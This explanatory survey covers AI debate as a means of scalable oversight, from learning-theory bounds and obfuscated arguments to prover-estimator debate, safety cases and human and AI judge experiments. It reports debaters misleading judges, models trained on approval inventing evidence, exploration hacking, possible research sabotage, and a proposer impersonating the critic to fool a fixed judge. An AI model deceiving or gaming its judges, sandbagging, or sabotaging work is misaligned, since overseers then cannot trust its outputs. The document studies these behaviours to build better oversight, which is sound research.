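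Some infinite sets are easy to learn. If exactly one of infinitely many arguments is a trick, the dimension is 1, because a judge can accept every argument until the trick fools it once and reject that argument from then on.

Other sets that look simple are impossible to learn in this sense. Suppose every argument has a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the judge has to find the cut-off above which arguments are bad. An adversary can always present a score between the highest known good one and the lowest known bad one, and then reveal that the judge guessed wrong. Some cut-off always fits the answers so far, so the adversary can keep causing mistakes forever. If the scores allowed only 1,024 cut-offs, the limit would again be 10 mistakes.

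The limit also disappears if each new trick needs a separate rule. If any combination of sound and unsound kinds of argument is possible, a judge can't use what it knows about the last hundred kinds to assess the next one, so debaters can fool it once with every new kind. The judge needs general rules that cover tricks it has not seen. The credit card customers who learned to avoid one fee showed little sign of learning such rules.

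*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) applies online learning to a model that checks the reasoning of another model, the generator, step by step. It separates accepting a bad step from rejecting a good one, and gives a version of Littlestone's measure that describes the best possible trade-off between the two. In the example with one trick among infinitely many arguments, a judge that must never accept a bad argument might have to reject good ones forever. Allowing the judge to accept a single bad argument removes the problem. Balcan and colleagues regard wrong rejections as often less harmful than wrong acceptances, because a system can ask the generator to try again. Wrong rejections do more damage in debate, because they reward the critic for a false objection.

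A judge also needs practice on arguments that respond to its own verdicts. Balcan and colleagues compare such practice with learning only from records of a generator working with an expert checker. In a case they construct, the learner wrongly rejects a good step, and the generator changes course and makes an error that almost never appeared in those records. A judge trained only on old debates could be unprepared in the same way.

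Their guarantees assume that some rule in the set is always correct and that someone reveals the first faulty step each time. In debate, the second assumption is harder to meet because the correct verdict is rarely known. If nobody reveals the truth, the judge does not know which rules to drop. A judge that treated its own verdicts as correct would discard the right rule the first time a trick succeeded, and further practice would reinforce the error. Developers can train the judge on questions with known answers, but the limit on mistakes applies only to those questions.

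### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The opponent cannot help the judge see through an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano describe this problem in *Debate update*, having encountered it in debates between people. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can tell which few of the many steps are wrong.

For example, suppose a debater defends a false answer to a physics question with an argument of 200 steps, all of which must hold. One step is false, and nobody can tell which. If the judge asks about any one step, the honest opponent can only reply that it is 99.5 percent likely to be right. The judge has time to check 20 steps at random, which gives a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw.

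Now suppose all 200 steps are true and a dishonest opponent claims that one is wrong. The judge hears the same reply about every step and again finds no error in 20 checks. A judge who first thought the two situations equally likely should still put the chance of a false conclusion at 47 percent. Barnes and Christiano found that in the physics arguments they studied, judges often had to be at least 99 percent sure about a single step to favor the honest side. They considered this requirement probably unreasonable.

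A liar can build such an argument without knowing where it fails. Barnes and Christiano suggest choosing a sub-claim that would be true if the liar's answer were right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The liar asserts the sub-claim, argues that it implies the answer, and then defends both parts the same way. If the sub-claim is true, the flaw must be in the step from it to the answer, and if it is false, the flaw is somewhere in its defense. The honest opponent has to guess which part to challenge, and has about one chance in 1,024 of guessing right ten times in a row. An opponent who could recognize the faulty part each time would reach the flaw in ten choices.

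Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but nobody knows what they are. The liar picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors. Splitting the ranges further poses the same problem. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because an honest debater might convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing whether any exist. They found no such obvious difference in their physics examples.

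Practice does not solve this problem. Even if the judge learns after the debate that the conclusion was false, the honest debater still cannot show which step was wrong, and the flaw in the next argument will be somewhere else. The judge could learn to reject every long argument whose steps must all hold, but would then reject the honest ones too. In terms of the mistake bound, no rule based on what the judge sees can be correct every time, because sound and unsound arguments look the same. Practice also does little for the honest debater, unless the debater becomes able to solve the harder problem on which the flaw depends.

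The blog post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses a way to show that the liar doesn't know the answer, without finding the flaw in its argument. The honest debater multiplies two primes it chose and asks a fresh copy of the liar where the factors of the product fall. If the copy answers wrongly, the judge learns that the liar cannot assess such claims. But the copy can admit that it does not know, and the judge then needs a reason to believe that the test problem is as hard as the original. For some problems, making a test case with a known answer is too difficult.

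Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not overturn it. The main theoretical proposal since then is meant to reward debaters for making robust arguments.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the opponent's task. The prover breaks a claim into parts, much as a proposer defends an answer. The estimator no longer has to find the false part and only says how likely each part is to be true. They first published the method in 2025, and the 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem. The revised debate works as follows:

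1. The prover says whether the original claim is true or false. The estimator gives the probability that it is true. The prover receives a small first reward if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of true and false sub-claims. A random draw from these probabilities gives each sub-claim a provisional answer, and a rule agreed in advance combines them into an answer for the current claim.
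4. The prover gains if this answer differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction that the prover predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The estimator receives the opposite reward.
5. The prover chooses one sub-claim, which becomes the next current claim, and the debate returns to step 2. The possible reward grows each time.
6. In the last round, a human judge's answer replaces the random draw.

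Suppose the prover defends a false claim by splitting it into four parts that must all hold. Exactly one part is false, and neither debater can tell which. In earlier forms of debate, the honest opponent had to pick one part to attack and would pick a true one three times out of four. The estimator can instead say, without contradiction, that the whole claim is certainly false and that each part has a 75 percent chance of being true.

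If a human judge then checks one part, the prover can say that 75 percent was too low. It gains 0.25 in the three cases out of four where the part is true and loses 0.75 in the fourth, for an average of zero. Saying that 75 percent was too high also averages zero. The prover could profit only if it knew more than the estimator about where the flaw is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, there is an estimator whose probabilities that prover cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. The estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover if each claim has few parts. Part of this computation grows as 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts, so the factor is 4,096 for four parts and about a billion for ten.

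The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that requires the correct answers, so nobody could run it. It shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find one. Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models in this way in *When Debate Fails*, and neither side learned to play well, but their experiments did not test obfuscated arguments.

The estimator's best response also depends on what the prover does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update. In the market analogy, this makes it important for the opponent, as well as the judge, to learn quickly.

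### Why the argument has to be stable

The estimator's defense against obfuscation can also defeat an honest argument. Suppose an argument has 100 parts that must all hold, and they do. A lying estimator says that the main claim is false because exactly one part is false, and it gives each part a 99 percent chance of being true. These numbers are consistent, and whichever part the prover chooses, the estimate is off by only one percentage point. An honest estimator would give the same numbers if one part really were false and it didn't know which.

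An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument, in which small errors about the parts cannot cause a large error about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing when each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If two thirds of studies support a drug and a majority is enough, ρ is 4. An argument with 100 parts that must all hold has a ρ of 100.

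If every honest argument for a true claim is unstable, the method rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this safe, because a dishonest prover still gains nothing, but the method is then useless for that question.

In October 2026, four of the six researchers behind the revision published a simpler method in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The prover states an answer for every part of its argument. The opponent then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these answers (ρ), and the prover loses if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, the opponent picks a part at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that part until a human can judge it.

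Suppose the prover says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim and that a majority is enough. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 answers must be wrong, so an opponent who picks one at random, without knowing which papers are flawed, finds a wrong one at least 26 percent of the time. If each paper's claims must be checked the same way, the chance of reaching an error shrinks at every level but is still at least 1/ρᵈ after d levels. The table gives an example with three levels and 99 parts at each.

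| What the conclusion requires | ρ | Average number of debates needed to catch a false claim, at most |
|---|---|---|
| A majority, when two thirds of the parts support it | about 4 | 64 |
| A majority, when 50 of the 99 parts support it | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 parts | 99 | 970,299 |

For the last kind of argument, choosing at random saves nothing compared with checking all 970,299 final claims. Li and colleagues prove that no other rules could do much better. Any method that can only ask the human judge questions, without knowing how the judge reaches an answer, needs roughly ρᵈ questions.

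For stable arguments, their method comes closest to a defense that works after any reset. The opponent's way of choosing a part works against any dishonest strategy, even an unfamiliar one, so the opponent does not have to learn each new trick. The guarantee covers each question, whereas prover-estimator debate works only on average over many questions. Both methods assume that the human judge answers the final, simple questions correctly.

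### Objections to the stability assumption

The most important objection is that many good arguments may not be stable. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a blog post about the first version, proves that a claim has a stable argument if enough independent pieces of evidence support it, but leaves open whether people can tell when evidence is independent. For example, ten news reports that rely on the same witness may look like ten independent pieces of evidence.

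Barnes replied in the comments that the new method does not solve the examples in which the problem first appeared. She had always understood the problem as how to recognize honest arguments that resemble obfuscated ones, and the method rejects both. She also pointed out that stability excludes any proof whose steps must all be correct. Irving agreed that the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checkable proofs for mathematical steps and use debate for less precise evidence.

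Barnes sees two remaining hopes. One is that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, perhaps because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. The other is a better method for telling when debaters understand an argument well enough to know which part would contain a flaw. A judge could then trust some long proofs without trusting every long argument.

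Other commenters questioned whether the debaters are evenly matched and whether the judge is reliable. If the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not, the prover can exploit the estimator's ignorance. Irving answered that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that the guarantee would not hold against a much stronger prover. A human judge who consistently rates pleasant claims as more probable would also give the prover an advantage, because the prover writes the sub-claims and chooses which to pursue. Irving called this a big issue that needs more work.

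### Training that continues during use

Even a successful debater may change its behavior when given new tasks after training. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) propose continuing the debates and the training while the system is in use, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results.

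The agent works in a data center with no outside connection. It runs for perhaps 12 hours on a question and returns something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data center. The safety case has to establish four claims:

- Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
- Debaters who play that well give wrong answers only rarely.
- Continued training stops the error rate from rising much during use.
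- The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Continued training supports the third claim. A debate evaluates each answer and action, and the company retrains the model after every k of them, so a new trick can go uncorrected for at most k actions, if the debates detect it at all.

With a perfect reward, the total loss compared with an ideal system is at most proportional to Lk√T, where L is the largest loss from one action and T is the number of actions. This limit only doubles when the number of actions quadruples. But if debate still rewards a fraction ε of wrong answers, Buhl and colleagues add a second term, LεT, which grows in proportion to T. Suppose k is 10 and ε is 1 percent. Leaving out constant factors, the first term is 1,000L after 10,000 actions and the second is 100L. Both reach 10,000L after a million actions, and beyond that the second term is larger. More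 frequent retraining reduces only the first term.

The size of ε depends heavily on the judge, which in this plan is a model that imitates human judgment. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training but systematic errors to remain. They suggest testing human judges on questions with known answers, though good results there might not carry over to other subjects. A debater might also define the same word differently in two sub-claims. A judge who sees only one sub-claim would not notice, and prover-estimator debate does not prevent this.

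Another threat is exploration hacking, in which a debater avoids trying a successful strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. A critic might hold back a good counterargument that it did not want people to know about, leaving a trick unexposed even though exposing it would earn a reward. A prover might also hold back. One proposed test is to keep the prover fixed and train the critic further. If the prover's reward does not fall significantly, that is evidence against exploration hacking by the prover. Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule out exploration hacking and call this lack a major gap.

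Continued training can also make the agent more capable, so it needs fewer bad actions to do serious damage. Buhl and colleagues judge their overall argument "not strong with current techniques." *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases of this general kind for seldom considering how to reduce harm over a system's whole life. Continued training partly answers that criticism, because it makes safety something a company has to maintain after release.

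The plan applies only where a few errors do little damage. If one bad action could cause a catastrophe, retraining the agent afterward would be too late. For such cases, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating possible actions before the agent takes any of them, though they are far from confident that this would be enough.

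## Debates before human judges

In 2019, AI models could not yet argue well enough to test debate, so a team at OpenAI used people instead. One person honestly defended the right answer to a physics question, and another tried to convince the judge of a wrong one. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the team's work in the second half of that year.

The researchers took most of their questions from a book of short physics puzzles. One was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Whenever debates failed, they identified the dishonest tactic responsible, changed the rules to stop it and ran more debates.

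The first judges were online workers, who rushed. The team then switched to capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters, but even those who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer. After that, the team worked mainly on the debate rules.

### A new rule for each dishonest tactic

In the first debates, the two sides exchanged short messages, and the dishonest debater could dodge questions. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

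The team responded with a fixed structure. Each debater makes a few claims and objects to the other's claims, and the next round deals with only one of these disputes. After several rounds the disagreement is very narrow, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

A dishonest debater could still mislead the judge by breaking the problem down into claims that were each true but together suggested a wrong answer. The honest debater then had no false claim to attack. Barnes and colleagues had both debaters present their own case at the same time, so that the honest one was not limited to criticizing a misleading one. In their December 2020 update, Barnes and Christiano describe a further rule, under which each round includes the question of which answer its claims support. The honest debater can choose that question as the next dispute.

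Another rule changed the judges' task from deciding whether a claim was true to deciding which of two answers to a question was better. This dealt with arguments over what "true" means, such as whether "The King of France is bald" is true or false when France has no king.

The fixed structure made a different problem, ambiguity, more visible. A claim of at most 250 characters can have several meanings when it is separated from the rest of the argument. In a debate about a tub containing a floating iceberg with air trapped inside, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. If "the iceberg" includes the trapped air, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the amount displaced doesn't change. The debater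 could switch between these meanings depending on which step the opponent challenged.

The remedy was cross-examination, which lets the honest debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy has no information about which step is now in dispute, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning. If copies consistently answer that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If their answers differ, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

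Human debaters can't be copied as easily as AI models, so one substitute was to return to the disputed claim, have the debater who made it settle on a meaning, and replay the debate from there. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in practice, though they expected a debater might still get around it by being evasive.

Barnes and Christiano list two more fixes without saying when the team introduced them. Because a debater could stall by repeatedly returning to the same question, the team deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next dispute. Debaters could also gain by overstating their confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99 percent. If the judge prefers whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. The team instead used a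 score that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. With a logarithmic penalty, the honest debater loses 0.10 points on average and the dishonest one loses 0.18.

The team could not find a rule that prevented obfuscated arguments. In an early case, Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. As the dishonest debater, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, because it would allow a perpetual motion machine if there were no friction. But Barnes could not find the faulty step. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed that a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied.

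### Why changing the rules differs from training the judge

In this work, the debate rules improved much more than the judges did. The team used a short test to select judges for skills they already had. Judges had to answer five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them.

A rule can protect a judge who has never seen the tactic it addresses. In terms of the market model, the rule increases the share of arguments that a judge can check without help, and a new tactic does not undo that gain. For example, cross-examination still works against shifting definitions after debaters have switched to obfuscated arguments.

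The sequence of tactics also differs from a series of resets, because all the tactics were available from the start. Barnes and Christiano note that obfuscated arguments are less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has many easier options. The rules removed those options one by one and left a tactic that takes more effort to prepare. If every remaining tactic were harder to use than the one before, new rules would gradually make resets harder, which protects customers in the market model. But nobody could stop the last tactic in this series, the obfuscated argument.

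Barnes and colleagues report these results through examples, so it is hard to tell how much each rule improved accuracy. The researchers also played many of the debates themselves and wanted to find weaknesses. They may therefore have found new tactics faster than ordinary debaters would, though perhaps more slowly than an AI model training on thousands of debates.

### Debate compared with a single adviser

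Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy more systematically in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. The debaters read a science fiction story and argued for two different answers to a question about it. The judge could read only their arguments and the short quotations they chose from the story.

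After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was, could ask questions, and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. For example, a judge who assigned the right answer a probability of 90 percent after two extra rounds scored about −0.25, while one who assigned it 50 percent at the start and then stopped scored −1.

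In the comparison condition, the judge talked to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4, then a leading AI model, as both debater and adviser.

| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| One human adviser | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
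| Two AI debaters | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| One AI adviser | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The difference between human debate and a human adviser was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy because the judges were often too confident when they were wrong. Judges with a human adviser would have scored better on average if they had said 50 percent at the start and ignored the adviser.

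Michael and colleagues suggest that skilled debaters make debate more accurate and skilled advisers make advice less reliable. The table fits this pattern, but the differences between human and AI debaters were not statistically significant, and GPT-4 was unusually bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when the AI adviser defended the wrong answer and 74 percent when it defended the right one. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time.

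Obfuscated arguments caused little trouble in these debates, perhaps because a quotation from the story could often settle a dispute. Most mistakes had simpler causes. In 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 25 percent, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. These percentages are rough because they describe only about two dozen wrong verdicts. A rule requiring one more round might prevent some of the mistakes without any change to the judge.

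In earlier experiments, also with reading questions, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help judges. Michael and colleagues think their longer debates worked better because a debater always had to expect another reply. Their judges also depended more on the debaters, since judges in the earlier experiments could skim the story for 90 seconds.

### Whether these judges improved with practice

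The New York study ran from February to August 2023 and gave its judges good conditions for learning. Judges saw the correct answer after every debate, and a leaderboard ranked them by average score. Participants met regularly to review debates that had gone wrong and share advice. One suggestion was to present an adviser with a plausible case for the opposite answer, so that the adviser would have to produce evidence against it.

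The meetings also produced tactics for dishonest advisers. They could say that the story contained no evidence for the other answer if the judge asked for it, and could appear cooperative if the judge became suspicious. Both sides were therefore learning at the same time, as in the laboratory markets.

Judges also came to share a general rule of penalizing lies heavily, though nobody had told them to. They usually decided against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. This rule can work against lies a judge has never seen before, but it can also backfire, because a dishonest debater sometimes persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied.

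Michael and colleagues do not report whether accuracy rose over these months. Accuracy varied a lot between judges, and the best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, but these differences could reflect talent as much as practice. The order of the sessions also complicates the main comparison, because the researchers added the single adviser only in June, when judges had more experience overall but less with that format.

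Even a direct comparison of early and late debates would have detected only a large change. With 77 debates in each half, accuracy would have to differ by about 12 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance variation. Finding no change could also mean that judges and debaters had improved equally.

### Judges who already believe the wrong answer

Participants in the New York study had no opinions about the unfamiliar stories before the debates, but people often do have opinions about scientific and political questions, and a debater can exploit them. Carro and colleagues therefore chose ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft, and recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and incorrect general beliefs about them. One copy of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, with three turns each and at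 most 100 words per turn. Participants chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate. In total, 507 people took part in five versions of the experiment, and the researchers also tested AI models as judges.

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
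| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Human judges improved by a statistically significant amount after debate, from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people, but their final accuracy was still low. If all 92 had guessed, they would have got at least 53 right about one time in eleven. People who talked to a single adviser ended about nine percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of this size.

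Debate significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-5.2 and significantly reduced that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Claude Sonnet 4 also became less accurate, but the drop was not statistically significant. The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, refers to these changes, not to overall accuracy. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were right far more often than people both before and after the debate.

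Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The AI judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they had less to gain. In an earlier experiment by Khan and colleagues, debaters could read a text that the judges could not, and debate helped both human and AI judges. The difference in ability between judge and debater may also matter. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters to benefit, while small models may have been unable to assess their arguments. Carro and colleagues call this explanation tentative because they did not vary the difference in ability directly.

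Across the debates and group sessions, people who were at least 75 percent confident after the debate were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all participants. Developers could give more weight to confident verdicts in training, although debaters might then learn to make judges confident.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar experiment on claims about COVID-19. Human judges were more accurate after a debate than after talking to a single adviser, whether they began with mainstream or skeptical views, but those with mainstream views benefited more. Mainstream judges who remained wrong gained more confidence from a single adviser than from a debate. Participants judged 8.8 debates each on average, which is closer to repeated judging than a design in which each person sees only one.

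### Models that learned to win human approval

The debaters in these experiments were people or AI models that had not trained on the judges' verdicts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what such training does when there is no opponent. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train a model on people's ratings of its answers. In practice, developers mostly train the model on automatic predictions of these ratings.

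Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. For the reading questions, they used two substitutes for human judgment, one based on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to check answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

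| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often. The reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the students tried, even when it was wrong. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training and still made more mistakes.

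In their 2026 re-examination, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code behind these results, which had looked like strong evidence that ordinary training teaches models to confuse people. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, and may explain much of the original result. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims.

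Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval rewards misleading people, but their correction means the 2024 study's percentages are a poor guide to how much ordinary training increases the problem. The original experiment may still show that tactics a model learns against an automatic substitute for human judges can also fool people. This matters for debate because developers would probably use such substitutes there too. The experiment could not show whether people learn to resist these tactics, because the researchers did not follow the same people through repeated rounds of training.

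### No measurements of the same judges over time

None of the studies reported here measures whether the same human judges become harder to fool as debaters adapt to them. The New York study comes closest, because the same group debated and judged for months, but it reports no trend in accuracy. At OpenAI, debaters looked for new tactics while the researchers changed the rules, so any improvement would have had several possible causes.

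As a result, nobody knows whether human judges learn from debates, or how fast. It is also unclear whether a judge who has learned to notice shifting definitions would be better at noticing invented evidence, or how long such skills last without practice.

An experiment could answer part of this question by training debaters on the verdicts of one group of judges, then showing the resulting debates to those judges and to newcomers. If the experienced judges were more accurate on the same debates, they would have learned something useful. If both groups did worse with each generation of debaters, the debaters would be improving faster than the judges could make up for through practice. Showing the experienced judges a tactic that neither group had seen would test whether what they learned carries over to new tactics.

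The experiment would need questions with known answers, so that judges could see when they were wrong and learn from it. Michael and colleagues warn that such feedback may not be available once debate is in use. Judges might then stop improving while the debaters continued to train on their verdicts.

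## Training debaters against a judge that does not learn

Unlike a human judge, an AI judge that its developers never update cannot learn from practice, so only the opposing debater or the rules of the debate could stop a debater from exploiting it. Several experiments in 2026 tested how well these safeguards work.

### How the DeepMind experiment worked

Kenton and colleagues trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary school students. The fixed judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve about 67 percent of the problems alone. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

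A single model acted as both proposer and critic, with different instructions for each role. The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Both could first reason in private. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and these votes determined how the proposer and critic shared the reward.

The researchers compared debate with two other kinds of training. In one, the judge saw only the solution, with no critic. In the other, a program replaced the judge and checked the final answer against the correct one, which shows roughly how well the model could do with reliable rewards.

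They also needed a way to track the judge. The share of correct verdicts can mislead, because a judge that approves everything scores well when most solutions are correct. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient instead:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and TN the number of wrong ones it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right, around 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to whether the solutions are correct, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The table shows three hypothetical judges who each see 70 correct solutions and 30 wrong ones.

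| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Verdicts that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 87% | 0.69 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Fooled by the critic | 14 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 43% | 0.21 |

The judge that the proposer has fooled is still right 72 percent of the time, but its coefficient is low because it accepts almost everything. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling coefficient as a sign of hacking, whichever debater causes it.

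### What the proposer learned without a critic

Without a critic, accuracy peaked early and then fell. The proposer learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and, above all, impersonate the judge or the absent critic. About 90 percent of solutions contained an impersonation when training was 30 percent complete, and almost all did by 60 percent.

In one problem, a secretary always types the letter on top of a pile. During the day, the boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the pile in order, and the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The question was how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that the secretary would type letter 9 first, and counted the 2⁷ = 128 sets of earlier letters that might remain. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain,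 there are k + 2 possible orders. Summing over all 128 sets gives 704.

After the calculation, the proposer added an imaginary review by the critic, who is named Bob in the instructions: "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." The judge approved the answer. Over the run, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although nobody had changed the judge.

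A trick like this is useful because it works on any problem. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. The model that learned from true answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had practiced, while the model that learned from the judge's verdicts lost less of its reward. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. A debater may therefore need only one good trick to fool the judge on a whole subject.

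Two defenses without a critic also failed. When the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, hacking started sooner. When the proposer had to write short numbered steps, accuracy reached a lower peak and then fell faster.

### What the critic changed

With a critic, the proposer no longer impersonated anyone late in training, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed close to its peak. That peak was 74.7 percent with debate, 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent with true answers as the reward. Kenton and colleagues express the gain as a share of the gap between the judge's rewards and perfect ones:

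(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45 percent

This figure is uncertain because it comes from only four debate runs, three runs without a critic, and one run with true answers. If the run with true answers had peaked one percentage point higher, the share would have been 37 percent.

The stability matters more than the two extra points, because finding the peak requires the true answers, which developers would not have for the questions where they need debate. They could easily train past the peak without noticing, and without a critic that would make the results much worse.

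One late debate shows how a critic can help the judge. The proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression, and its solution depended on a certain sum reaching a lower limit. The critic objected, in fewer than 100 words, that the sum could not reach this limit, because a cubic equation that needed three positive roots would then have only one. The judge, which nobody had trained to notice such mistakes, worked through the objection and correctly ruled against the proposer. In another debate, the critic invented a flaw in a correct solution to a logarithm problem, but the judge checked the algebra and dismissed the objection.

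In the market model, customers have to discover for themselves that a product has changed. Here the critic told the judge where to look, so the judge did not need to remember anything from earlier debates.

The critic did this because its reward depended on the proposer losing, not because it was honest. The usual instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but by late training it rarely conceded. Rewards also overrode instructions to the proposer. When the researchers told the proposer to hide a mistake and give a wrong answer, accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the usual peak. They call this a relatively mild test, and have not yet tried it on models that learned to deceive during training.

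### Whether the debaters kept finding new tricks

The win rate could stay steady even if both debaters kept changing tactics to beat each other. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from slightly different points in the same run, up to 5 percent of the run apart. If a debater is still improving, its later versions should do better against the same opponent.

Proposers improved in this way for about the first 40 percent of the run and critics for about the first 25 percent. Neither improved consistently after that, and there were no clear cycles of tactics falling out of use and returning. This is the most direct test so far for repeated resets in debate training, and it found none. It compared only neighboring versions, so it could have missed slow cycles. The critic also had a 100-word limit, which ruled out its most successful tactic.

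### When the critic fools the judge

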